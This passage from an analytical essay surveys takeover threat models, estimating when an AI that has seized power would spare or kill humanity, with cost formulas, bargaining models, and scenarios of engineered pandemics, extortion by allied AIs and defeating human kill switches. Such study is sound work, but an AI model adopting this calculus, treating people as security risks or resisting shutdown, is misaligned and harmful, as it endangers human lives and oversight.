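One commenter points out that an upload the AI never restarts is effectively dead. Greenblatt agrees, but he thinks running some uploads would take so few resources that any motive at all would be enough for the AI to do it. People might then live on inside the AI's computers, where they could think and talk but would find it much harder to build anything.

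### When a tiny remainder decides

The AI does better by leaving people free if

B + K > S + U

Here B is how much more free people are worth to it than their records. K is what it would lose by killing and scanning everyone, including the risk that this goes wrong. S is the security cost and U is the extra upkeep. With the upper limits in the table, S + U is about 2 × 10^−9.

If the AI has no use for free people and doesn't care about them, B is zero and the choice depends on K. K might not be tiny, because people who learned that they were about to die would have nothing left to lose. If guarding them carried a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and killing them carried a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, guarding them would be safer.

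But that seems unlikely for an AI that guards people so well. If it watched them closely enough to stop them from building a computer, it could probably also kill them without warning, and it would face the risk of attacking them only once. K would then be smaller than S, and an AI with linear goals would kill people to save a billionth of its resources.

Christiano's estimate doesn't contradict this. He guesses that killing people would gain the AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, so he argues that even a tiny preference about people would outweigh the gain. Soares answers in *But why would the AI kill us?* that he was writing only about an AI with no such preference. They disagree much more about the size of B than about what happens if it is zero.

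Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that even an AI with a modest goal would keep working to remove small doubts. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it goes on building sensors and computers to check. Each check makes success slightly more probable, and its goal gives it no reason to stop.

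The paperclip AI would take more extreme precautions than an AI with linear goals. The linear AI always has other uses for its resources, so it stops adding precautions when the next one would use more resources than it saved. The paperclip AI has no other use for its resources once it has made its million paperclips, so it would use up a whole star to make success a trillionth more likely. If people were a threat to the paperclips, it would have no reason to tolerate them either.

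### Bounded goals

A goal is bounded if, beyond some point, more resources don't help achieve it. People are less of a threat to an AI with a bounded goal in some ways, but not in all.

Suppose two AIs each own a billion stars. The first has linear goals, so it values every star equally, and the second wants only the output of a single star, forever. If people have a one-in-a-billion chance of building a rival that takes half of everything, the first AI loses half a star on average. The second loses nothing it wants, because it needs one star and would still have 500 million. But if the rival would take everything, both AIs risk losing all they value, and the second has 999,999,999 spare stars it could use to reduce that risk.

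Bounded goals therefore give the AI fewer things to worry about, but they don't make it more tolerant of the risks that remain. They do mean that it gives up less by keeping people around. The second AI wouldn't miss the resources that people used, so for it U is zero, and a faint wish to have people around would only have to outweigh the risk.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* discusses bounded goals in AIs that haven't taken over. It argues that developers should give an AI things it wants that they can easily provide, such as a high score for its work, so that it has less reason to rebel. One hypothetical AI wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. Such an AI would try to take over only if it was more confident of winning than of its developers keeping their promises.

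After a takeover, the same AI would be guarding its own reward, and free people would be among the things that might take it away. A one-in-a-billion chance of that is ten million times smaller than the 1% chance the AI would accept for something it wanted. It would therefore readily leave people free if they gave it something it wanted, but it would have no reason to accept even that small a risk if they gave it nothing.

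AIs may also have a mixture of goals. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, the ambitious ones effectively determine what it does, although the easy ones still make it very averse to getting caught. A ruling AI with mostly modest wants could similarly satisfy them with a tiny part of what it owned and devote the rest to its one ambitious goal. It would then mind losing half its stars.

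Nobody knows which kind of goals a ruling AI would have. The post describes an attempt to find out what Claude 4.6 Opus wanted by offering it rewards for completing a task, but the model generally denied having preferences of its own. The post also warns that satisfying those AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy won't work indefinitely, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would probably still take control.

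An AI might instead satisfice, accepting any option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. If "good enough" means a 99.9999% chance of keeping what it has, guarding people easily qualifies when the risk is one in a billion, but so does killing them. Bostrom warns that such an AI may adopt the first adequate plan it thinks of, however drastic. It would have no particular reason to spare people, even though it would not need to kill them to remove the remaining risk.

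### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An AI might instead treat very unlikely events as if they were impossible. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested doing this for probabilities below 1 in 10,000. He took that to be roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, a risk such men don't worry about. An AI with Buffon's threshold would ignore a one-in-a-billion risk from people. It would also ignore a one-in-a-million risk, which might be a more realistic estimate once it allowed for mistakes in its own reasoning.

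Philosophers who favour ignoring probabilities below some threshold argue that we would otherwise have to behave strangely. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with a huge sum. You are almost sure he is lying. But if you multiply the sum by its probability, he can always make handing over the wallet look like a good bet by promising more. If you ignore tiny probabilities, you keep your wallet. Experience also can't confirm probabilities this small, so an agent that took them seriously might spend a fortune because of a rounding error.

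People under a ruling AI could try the stranger's trick themselves by telling it that it might be in a simulation whose owners would reward it generously for sparing humanity. Christiano takes seriously a version of this, suggesting that humans who keep control of their own future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won an easy victory, and offer resources to the ones that behave kindly. An AI with a threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities might dismiss this offer along with the danger of resistance, so the threshold wouldn't necessarily help people.

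One objection to ignoring risks below a threshold is that the result depends on how the risks are divided. One person poses almost no threat to a superintelligence in any one year. If the AI judged each person and each year separately, it would ignore all of them and leave its machines unguarded, even though small risks add up. The AI could apply the threshold to its whole policy instead, but it isn't clear what period or which dangers that should cover. The risk from people might be below the threshold over a century but above it over a million years, and the AI could add the other dangers it faces to the total.

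A threshold also leads to strange choices between gambles. Suppose an agent starts with a certain prize and can switch through a long series of gambles, each 99% as likely to pay out as the one before but paying a thousand times as much. Each switch looks like an excellent deal, but after about 2,060 of them the agent has exchanged a certain prize for a one-in-a-billion chance of a far larger one. An agent with a threshold will refuse to switch at some point, turning down a prize a thousand times larger because the odds are 1% worse. An agent without one may keep switching to the end. Both seem unreasonable, and philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

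People don't behave as if they had a fixed threshold either. The chance of a fatal crash on a short drive is around one in ten million. Hardly anyone stays home because of that risk, but most people fasten their seat belts, because it takes only a second. Similarly, an AI might consider the risk from humanity far too small to justify giving up a star, but still remove that risk if doing so took almost no effort.

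We have little idea which of these policies an AI would follow. In training, it would make far fewer than a billion decisions of any one kind, so developers would hardly ever reward or correct how it handled one-in-a-billion risks. It might learn from human writing to ignore such risks, as people do, but it might also reason its way out of that habit later.

### Reasons to accept the risk

If B isn't zero, the AI may leave people free even though it would be slightly safer without them. It might care about people, expect to benefit from them, or want to avoid a decision it couldn't take back.

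Christiano argues that an AI would quite likely care slightly about people. Most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks AIs will probably have similarly messy preferences, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that such a mind wouldn't care at all. But he admits that an AI could instead slightly dislike having people around, in which case it wouldn't help that sparing them takes few resources.

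Soares thinks it moderately likely that the AI will care a little about something like humans. He expects it to build an improved imitation of humanity instead of keeping the original. He points out that people who set out to preserve nature might well change it a lot, for example to stop wild animals from suffering.

Published estimates of how likely an AI is to have a motive to keep people alive differ widely, which isn't surprising with so little evidence. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive of this kind and that it would be enough to save people from the AI's industry. A reader who commented on the piece at Redwood's site put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10–15%, with about 1% for care learned in training, 1% for deals with humans in other branches of the universe who had kept control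 of their AI, and 5–10% for trade with aliens.

Greenblatt lists reasons a small motive might not be enough. The AI might be racing against other AIs, or it might never get round to such a minor task. It might also be so impatient that it would lose more than a millionth of everything it valued by waiting a month. Impatience would help people in one way, because an AI that cared little about the distant future would have less to fear from a rival that people might build in a century.

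The AI could also have a reason to keep people alive if others offered it something in return. These might be aliens it expects to meet, or agents it will never meet. In the second case, each side would act on its prediction of what the other would do in return, which philosophers call acausal trade. Greenblatt gives a 75% chance that such deals would make keeping people alive worth more than a ten-billionth of the AI's resources, assuming that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody offers it more to do something else with us.

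But the buyers may not want free people. One commenter thinks stored humans would sell to the widest range of buyers, since the AI could rebuild the solar system around them later. It would lose only the few buyers who insisted that humanity continue without a break. Some aliens might prefer an untouched copy to people who had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Greenblatt replies that buyers who pay for human survival will mostly want what people want, and that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad as killing people.

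The security cost is a reason to side with the commenter. Unlike stored people, free people could build a rival while the AI waited for a customer, so buyers who wanted free people would have to pay enough extra to cover that risk. In another footnote, Soares suggests that the AI might kill us to stop us from making other AIs, before it could turn us into better trading partners.

Killing everyone is also irreversible. An AI that leaves people alive can change its mind later, and that option has some value. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI will eventually discover that living people are worth more to it than their records, by a millionth of its resources. Keeping the option open is then worth a billionth of its resources on average, which equals the expected loss at Christiano's limit.

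Timing strengthens this argument for sparing people. The risk they pose probably fades over time, so killing them would add the most to the AI's safety at the start, when it has had the least time to learn what they are worth. Killing them ten years later would add much less.

Good records weaken the argument from irreversibility. If the AI could restore people from scans, scanning them wouldn't be irreversible, and it could test the scans by reviving a few people. Irreversibility is a reason not to kill people without records, or before the AI is sure the records work, but it is a much weaker reason to leave them free.

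### Whether slight care means a fixed share

Most estimates of whether people would survive assume that an AI that cares slightly about people will give them a slight share of its resources. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* calls this a fallacy. Suppose the AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to preserve the Earth. That galaxy has around a hundred billion stars, and the AI would have to prefer the Earth to anything else it could do with them. Similarly, if you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples, unless you get tired of peaches or particularly want variety.

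The commenter adds that if small motives do count, we also have to worry about strange ones. The AI might kill everyone while acting on a slight wish to make the Earth as beautiful or law-abiding as possible.

Greenblatt replies that the fruit example describes a slight preference, while he means caring enough to give up a small share of one's resources when the decision comes up. He accepts that an AI caring only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare people. But even people who mostly judge actions by their consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, and he thinks a similar reluctance could fairly naturally arise in AIs.

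The first commenter thinks this describes humans well, and also minds made of factions that bargain over resources, but not a typical AI trained by trial and error. Another finds it absurd to expect a superintelligence to ignore scale like this, because the same habit would damage many of its other abilities. A third roughly estimates that the matter the AI would give up to keep one person comfortable could do as much computation in a second as all of today's computers could in about three billion years.

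The critics are right that the word "slight" doesn't imply a fixed share. But the estimate about computation shows only that a small share can be a huge amount, which Greenblatt already accepts. He claims that some minds don't decide by comparing amounts. Humans are the only example we have of such minds, which is enough to show that they are possible but not that AIs will be like this.

The reader on Redwood's site shows how much this matters with a model in which an AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Sparing eight billion people is then worth as much to it as eight million stars, so it wouldn't kill them just to use the solar system. But suppose a billionth of its future resources is a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. A delay that wasted that much would lose the AI 12,500 times the value it places on sparing everyone, and wasting even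 a trillionth would lose it about 12 times that value. This AI would therefore kill everyone to avoid a short delay, even though it would prefer not to kill anyone.

The same applies to the risk of resistance. If the AI cares enough about people to give up a hundred-millionth of whatever it has, it can accept a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, however much it has. If it would give up at most eight million stars for them, it can no longer accept that chance once it has more than 8 × 10^15 stars to lose, or about 80,000 galaxies.

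Once the AI owned that many galaxies, people on Earth could hardly threaten most of them. But a patient AI with linear goals would count its future galaxies from the start, and a rival that defeated it while it was still on Earth would take away all the galaxies it expected to reach. Its fixed amount of care would therefore be too small from the first day, when people would have the best chance of building that rival.

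## How the security cost depends on how lopsided the takeover was

Eight billion people could be anything from a serious danger to no trouble for an AI that had taken over, depending on how easily it had won. The margin affects how likely people are to ruin the AI, how much effort it must spend guarding them, and how risky killing them would be. These don't all change at the same rate, so people aren't always safer under a stronger AI.

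### Narrow, clear and overwhelming wins

After a narrow win, one it could easily have lost, the AI controls most governments and the largest data centres, but people still run its power stations and chip factories, and some submarines, laboratories and server rooms are beyond its reach. Since it depends on human workers, it can't build much faster than human industry does, so its economy might take years to double. Guarding people takes a large share of its resources. With 20 million advanced chips, it would have one for every 410 people, and any chip it used for surveillance couldn't also do research. It would probably need human police and informers, who might change sides.

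In a clear win, people could have stopped the AI only with a good deal of luck. The AI has enough robots to run its own power supply and make its own chips, and its industry might double every few months. People still have their towns and farms, some hidden hardware, and the knowledge of how to build another AI. The AI has to control the chip supply, search for hidden chips, and watch the people most able to use them. This takes a small part of its resources, but it could still overlook something.

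In a lopsided takeover, the AI wins overwhelmingly and people control only what it lets them keep. The AI's industry might double every month and soon spread beyond the Earth. It can give every person several superintelligent guards using far less than a trillionth of the Sun's energy output.

These growth rates are guesses, but growth matters because it can turn a narrow win into a clear one, and because it determines how long guarding people delays the AI. Suppose guarding takes 10% of what the AI owns at the start, and that this amount stays fixed while the rest keeps doubling. The AI's productive industry will then always be 90% of the size it would otherwise have been. This delays it by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 doublings, which is 55 days if industry doubles every year and less than five days if it doubles every month.

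By the estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a delay of a month or so would lose the AI well under a billionth of its eventual resources. A 1% chance of losing everything would be at least ten million times worse. So for a patient AI with no competitors, most of the security cost would come from the remaining risk and very little from the guards, even after a narrow win.

### Whether weaker AIs would kill more people

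Christiano thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially if it is weak. A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat. It might also kill them because it had no other way to be sure they weren't dangerous. For a very powerful AI, he thinks the advantage of killing people would be negligible.

Greenblatt also thinks less powerful AIs would probably kill more people, because it would be harder for them to be almost certain of winning otherwise. If a takeover left an AI short of full power, it might exterminate most people to keep what it had. He estimates that AIs would kill a quarter of all people on average to gain or keep power, but he thinks the true figure could be a majority or almost nobody. The estimate includes deaths from failed takeover attempts. Across all causes, including extinction, he expects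 about half of all people to die on average.

A commenter under his post thinks killing for power is by far the most plausible route to extinction. An AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a competing AI. Once there were enough robots to replace human workers, it could release an engineered virus, which would simplify every later step of its plan. The commenter can imagine people surviving the takeover only if a single AI improves so quickly and so much that it can easily leave them alive. They add that Greenblatt is among those who find such a sudden jump least plausible.

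Greenblatt replies that an AI could also gain such a lopsided advantage slowly. He cites *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which an AI gradually builds up its control until killing large numbers of people makes almost no difference to its chances. Doing so earlier would have made the outcome less predictable and might have provoked a stronger response. He adds that an AI considering mass killing would have to weigh how much more it gained by killing 90% of people than by killing 30%.

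This is a good reason for an AI to delay killing people, but a weaker reason never to kill them. The AI in the story kills people at the end even though it hardly needs to.

Greenblatt also argues that coups involve surprisingly little killing, often because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy. Other commenters respond that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, and even those who only want a country's minerals need foreign buyers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI with its own industry would need neither subjects nor customers. The comparison with coups therefore works better for an AI that has won narrowly and still depends on human workers and allies.

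Greenblatt and his critics may both be right, but about different margins. The AI has to compare the security cost of leaving people free, S, with the cost of killing them, K. The shares in this table are invented for an AI that cares slightly about people and would give up a hundred-millionth of its resources, on top of their upkeep, to leave them free.

| Margin | Security cost, S | Cost of killing, K | Gain from killing, S − K | What this AI does |
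|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2% | 5% | −3% | Leaves people alive for now |
| Clear | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 | Kills them |
| Overwhelming | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 1 billion | Leaves them alive |

People are in the most danger when the AI can kill them safely but they still pose a real threat to it. An AI that won narrowly can't kill them without putting itself at risk, and one that won overwhelmingly gains too little from killing them. If the narrow winner kept growing, it would reach the dangerous middle stage, so people who survived the takeover might be in more danger a year later. Faster growth would shorten that stage.

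The pattern depends on K being large after a narrow win. If the AI already had a reliable virus and enough robots, K might be well below 2%, and the narrow winner would have the most to gain from killing people. Christiano and Greenblatt expect something closer to this second case.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, mainly because people would fight back. Greenblatt allows that the AI's industry could kill billions of people and leave the rest alive. Levin thinks that if the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die only as a side effect, the AI would have to disarm everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about people enough to take power without killing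 them, but too little to avoid killing billions afterwards.

Levin adds that defences tend to collapse suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He also compares extermination to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers. He also expects some rogue AIs to behave irrationally, since today's models often seem deluded or malicious when they defy people. Such an AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

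He gives a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures without a takeover. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

The argument that an AI would kill people because they might fight back is strongest if its win was narrow or clear. After an overwhelming win, even desperate resistance would achieve very little, so it would give the AI little extra reason to kill people. The AI could also move people into shelters before it damaged the oceans, which would give them less reason to fight.

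The comparison with plane crashes is less convincing. Everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, but people live all over the world and an AI could stop killing them at any point. Some disasters do kill an intermediate share of people. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population.

### War as a failed bargain

If fighting harms both sides, both can gain by making a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of this to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* In the model, an AI and humanity want the same resources. If they fight, the AI wins with probability w, the war destroys a fraction d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. On average, war gives the AI a share of w(1 − d) and people a share of (1 − w)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d for the two sides to share.

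If the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, it can expect to end up with 72% of the resources by fighting, and people can expect 8%. Both sides would do better with any deal that gave people between 8% and 28%. But if the AI is 99.9999% sure of winning and the war would destroy only a millionth of the resources, it won't give people more than about two millionths.

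Deals can still fail when both sides have a lot to lose, and Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between AIs and people. They might disagree about who would win, since they have never fought and each has a reason to bluff. They might be unable to trust each other's promises. If the AI is gaining power, people know it can demand better terms next year, so they have a reason to attack while they still can. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a similar shift in power. An AI that expects such an attack has a reason to attack first.

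Goldstein's third concern is that the two sides might not find a natural place to stop. Human armies sometimes limit a war by stopping at a coastline or sparing each other's cities. An AI might have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return. This gives some support to Levin's view that a conflict wouldn't end halfway, at least when the sides are fairly evenly matched.

His model is about AIs with roughly human-level power that haven't taken over, but an AI that had only narrowly won would be in a similar position. He explicitly leaves out dramatically stronger AIs. He says models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the difference in power grows.

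Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also treat the most capable AIs as a separate case, because they may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. In their view, an AI would meet this description only if it had cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything valuable, and used them so quickly that people couldn't even destroy their own factories out of spite. A superintelligence wouldn't automatically meet it. It might also benefit from human work for longer than one would expect, because the more valuable its own time became, the more it would gain by leaving less valuable jobs to people.

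Salib and Goldstein admit that this benefit disappears if people use something the AI is short of, such as energy. A ruling AI would also have to subtract the security cost from the value of people's work. Salib and Goldstein expect an AI to destroy people and use their resources once it has nothing to fear from them and nothing to gain from their work.

### How much harm people would have to threaten

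Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much harm people must be able to threaten if they want to stay as well off as they were before AI. The model has one unit of resources. People get a share x, the AI gets the rest, and people's well-being is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how much AI multiplies the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and no help (s = 1), which gave them a well-being of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, they reach the same level when sx = 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes their resources ten times as productive, they need a tenth of what they had.

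Now take an AI that doesn't need people or care about them. Its capability, κ, is how much it can produce towards its own goals with all the resources, so it produces κ(1 − x) if it gives people a share x. If the two sides can't agree, it takes everything, but people do some damage first. The loss they can impose, as a share of the AI's potential output, is γ, so the AI ends up with κ(1 − γ). It prefers a deal only if

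κ(1 − x) > κ(1 − γ), which means x < γ

People need more than 1/s to be better off than before, and the AI won't give them as much as γ. A deal that suits both is therefore possible only if

1/s < γ

At s = 10, people must be able to destroy more than 10% of what the AI could produce, but at s = 100 that threshold falls to 1%.

People could fall short and still survive. With s = 10 and γ = 5%, they could get almost 5% of the resources, which would make them about 62% as well off as before. But a large γ doesn't guarantee them a good deal. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people little more than they would have if bargaining broke down, which could be much less than they had before AI.

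An AI that still needs people has a second reason to share. Mohseni uses θ for the fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without human help, and the requirement becomes 1/s < 1 − θ + γ. The AI must also be willing to give people enough to keep them working. After a narrow win, θ might be 80% and γ 15%, which makes the right-hand side 35%, more than three times the 10% that people need when s = 10. After an overwhelming win, θ is 100%, so the right-hand side is just γ.

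What happens to γ as the AI grows depends on the kind of harm. If people can destroy a fixed amount of output, c, then

γ = c/κ

If c is 20 units, γ is 20% when κ is 100, 2% when κ is 1,000, and 0.002% when κ is a million. If s is 10, people lose their protection once κ reaches 200.

The threat of a rival AI doesn't shrink in this way, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that takes half of the output gives a γ of only 0.005%, which keeps people as well off as before only if s is above 20,000. At s = 10, they would need more than a one in five chance of building such a rival. So this lasting threat is probably much too small to bargain with.

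People could also keep up if their resources became more productive. With a fixed loss, the requirement is equivalent to s > κ/c, so people stay protected if s grows as fast as the AI's capability. Mohseni doubts that this can continue for long, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only up to a point.

The model assumes that γ shrinks rather than proving it. Mohseni's reason, which is sensible, is that a given amount of damage is a smaller share of a larger output. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prevent this by improving their defences as AIs improve, and mention proposals for a global "kill switch" that would shut down dangerous systems. That might work before a takeover, but a ruling AI would be very unlikely to let people build one.

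### When the same threat is a reason to kill

Threatening harm can help people get a better deal from the AI, but Mohseni notes that when they have nothing else to offer, the AI would be better off without them.

In Mohseni's model, a breakdown always causes the full loss, so the AI can't escape the threat by killing people. A real AI might be able to. If it kills everyone, it pays a cost k, and people have a probability q of carrying out their threat before they die. Killing them is then better for the AI than giving up a share x if

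k + qγ < x

Suppose people can destroy 20% of the AI's output and are asking for 10%, while killing them would take 1%. The AI makes the deal if people have at least a 45% chance of striking back, and otherwise kills them. Countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines for the same reason, so that even a successful surprise attack won't prevent retaliation.

The possibility of building a rival AI is a poor deterrent by this standard. A rival that still needs years of work can't retaliate after its builders are dead, so the project gives the AI a reason to kill them without making an attack more dangerous for it. A finished rival that started automatically if its owners stopped checking in would be a much better deterrent, but people would have to build it without getting caught.

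People and the AI also differ in how much harm matters to them. People need γ to be above 1/s to keep their old standard of living, but an AI that didn't care about them could have a reason to kill them to avoid an expected loss of a billionth of its resources.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, is more hopeful. In a reply to a critic there, he argues that as people lose influence, AIs can eliminate them more easily but have less reason to. He compares people to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of what anyone else wants. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, their opponents would have a reason to fight them. He thinks an AI attack on people would be unwise in the short run too, because any survivors would retaliate.

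Barnett is right that both quantities fall, but the AI's choice depends on which one falls further. Hunter-gatherers can't build a rival to a modern state, while people might still be able to build a rival AI. And being harmless hasn't always protected hunter-gatherers, many of whom lost their land to farmers who had little to fear from them. Barnett considers a similar worry about wild animals, which people often harm without meaning to. He answers that people can negotiate and might improve themselves enough to keep up with AI. He also thinks AIs might protect weaker agents because they too will eventually be overtaken by newer AIs. But an AI that ruled alone and controlled its successors wouldn't need that protection.

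Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a way to calculate when a threat becomes too small to bother with. An AI earns one unit of reward per time step, and at each step people shut it down with probability h. It can instead fight once, at a cost C, and be safe forever. The AI values a reward one step later at β times as much as the same reward now. (Saklakov writes γ for β and p for h.) Fighting is worthwhile if C is below

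C* = β/(1 − β) − 1/(1 − β(1 − h))

The first term is the reward the AI earns after a fight that takes one step, and the second is the reward it can expect if it lives with the danger. With β = 0.99 and h = 1%, C* is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps of reward to be safe. If h is 0.1%, C* is only about 8. At 0.01% it is slightly below zero, so the AI wouldn't fight even if all it lost was the one step of reward.

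This supports Barnett for an AI with a fixed amount of patience. But the formula implies that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, fighting is worthwhile whenever h is above ((1 − β)/β)². That threshold is about 1 in 10,000 for β = 0.99, one in a million for β = 0.999 and one in a trillion for β = 0.999999. A very patient AI could therefore find it worthwhile to kill people even when h is far too small for an impatient AI to do so.

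Saklakov modelled an AI that people still control, and assumed that it always wins if it fights. For an AI that has already taken over, fighting would mean killing everyone, and h would be the chance per step that people ruin it. Assuming certain success is reasonable after an overwhelming win but not after a narrow one. The less dangerous people are, the surer the AI has to be of success before attacking them makes sense. If a failed attack left the AI with nothing, then with β = 0.99 it would need at least a 51% chance of success when h = 1% and 92% when h = 0.1%, even if attacking used no resources.

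### When several AIs compete

An AI without competitors can ignore small delays. If several AIs share power and don't trust each other, even a small delay could matter a great deal. One that expands a few days before the others can get a much larger share, although the group gains almost nothing if all of them expand a few days sooner. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

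For example, if two equal AIs double their industry every month, a two-day head start makes one about 5% larger than the other. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, it ends up half the size of a rival that doesn't. If one spends 10% of its starting resources on guards, it stays 10% smaller than a rival without guards. That loss would set a sole ruler back by only a few days, but it might cause an AI at war to lose.

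Greenblatt adds that mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations. Most of them might gain nothing from a pandemic, but a single AI could start one. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of standing to gain, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten did. Saklakov similarly conjectures that a single AI with a reason to seize power could draw all the others into a conflict.

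Competition can also weed out the AIs that treat people well. In another part of Mohseni's paper, AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so those that leave nothing to people grow faster unless someone punishes them. If the kinder AIs leave people 10% of their resources, the average penalty on selfish AIs has to be more than 10% to stop them from spreading. Monitors that catch 20% of the selfish AIs and take 40% of what they have impose an average penalty of only 8%. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, the penalty also falls as selfish AIs become more common. A penalty that started at 20% would stop working once more than half of the AIs were selfish.

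The AIs might also cooperate against people. Barnett's critic in *Consider granting AIs freedom* points out that they could all gain by agreeing to wipe people out and divide up their property. They could also use that threat to extort people, who would have less to bargain with each year. The critic imagines the AIs' final offer might be a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett accepts that AIs might extort people, but expects them to create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this claim. If the AIs did form a lasting alliance, people would be in much the same position as under a single ruler.

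If the AIs don't cooperate, people may be able to play them off against each other. Mohseni finds that AIs competing for human workers offer people more, but never more than 1 − θ, the share of output that depends on human help. That share falls to zero once the AIs no longer need people. But this result covers only what people can produce, not the harm they could do to one AI on behalf of another.

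That harm could matter a great deal if the AIs are evenly matched. In a parliament where two parties have 50 seats each, one independent member can decide every vote, but could not change the result if one party had 70 seats. Similarly, people far too weak to threaten either AI alone might decide a close contest by sabotaging a power station or giving one side access to the other's computers.

If people could add only brute strength, and their help made one AI a millionth stronger, it would change the result only when the two AIs were within about a millionth of each other. But the AIs might not know exactly which of them was ahead, and a password or an unguarded door can be worth much more than the strength of the person who provides it. Each AI would then have a reason to offer people protection in return for their help, and a reason to kill any who might help its rival, even though both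 AIs were still as far above people as before.
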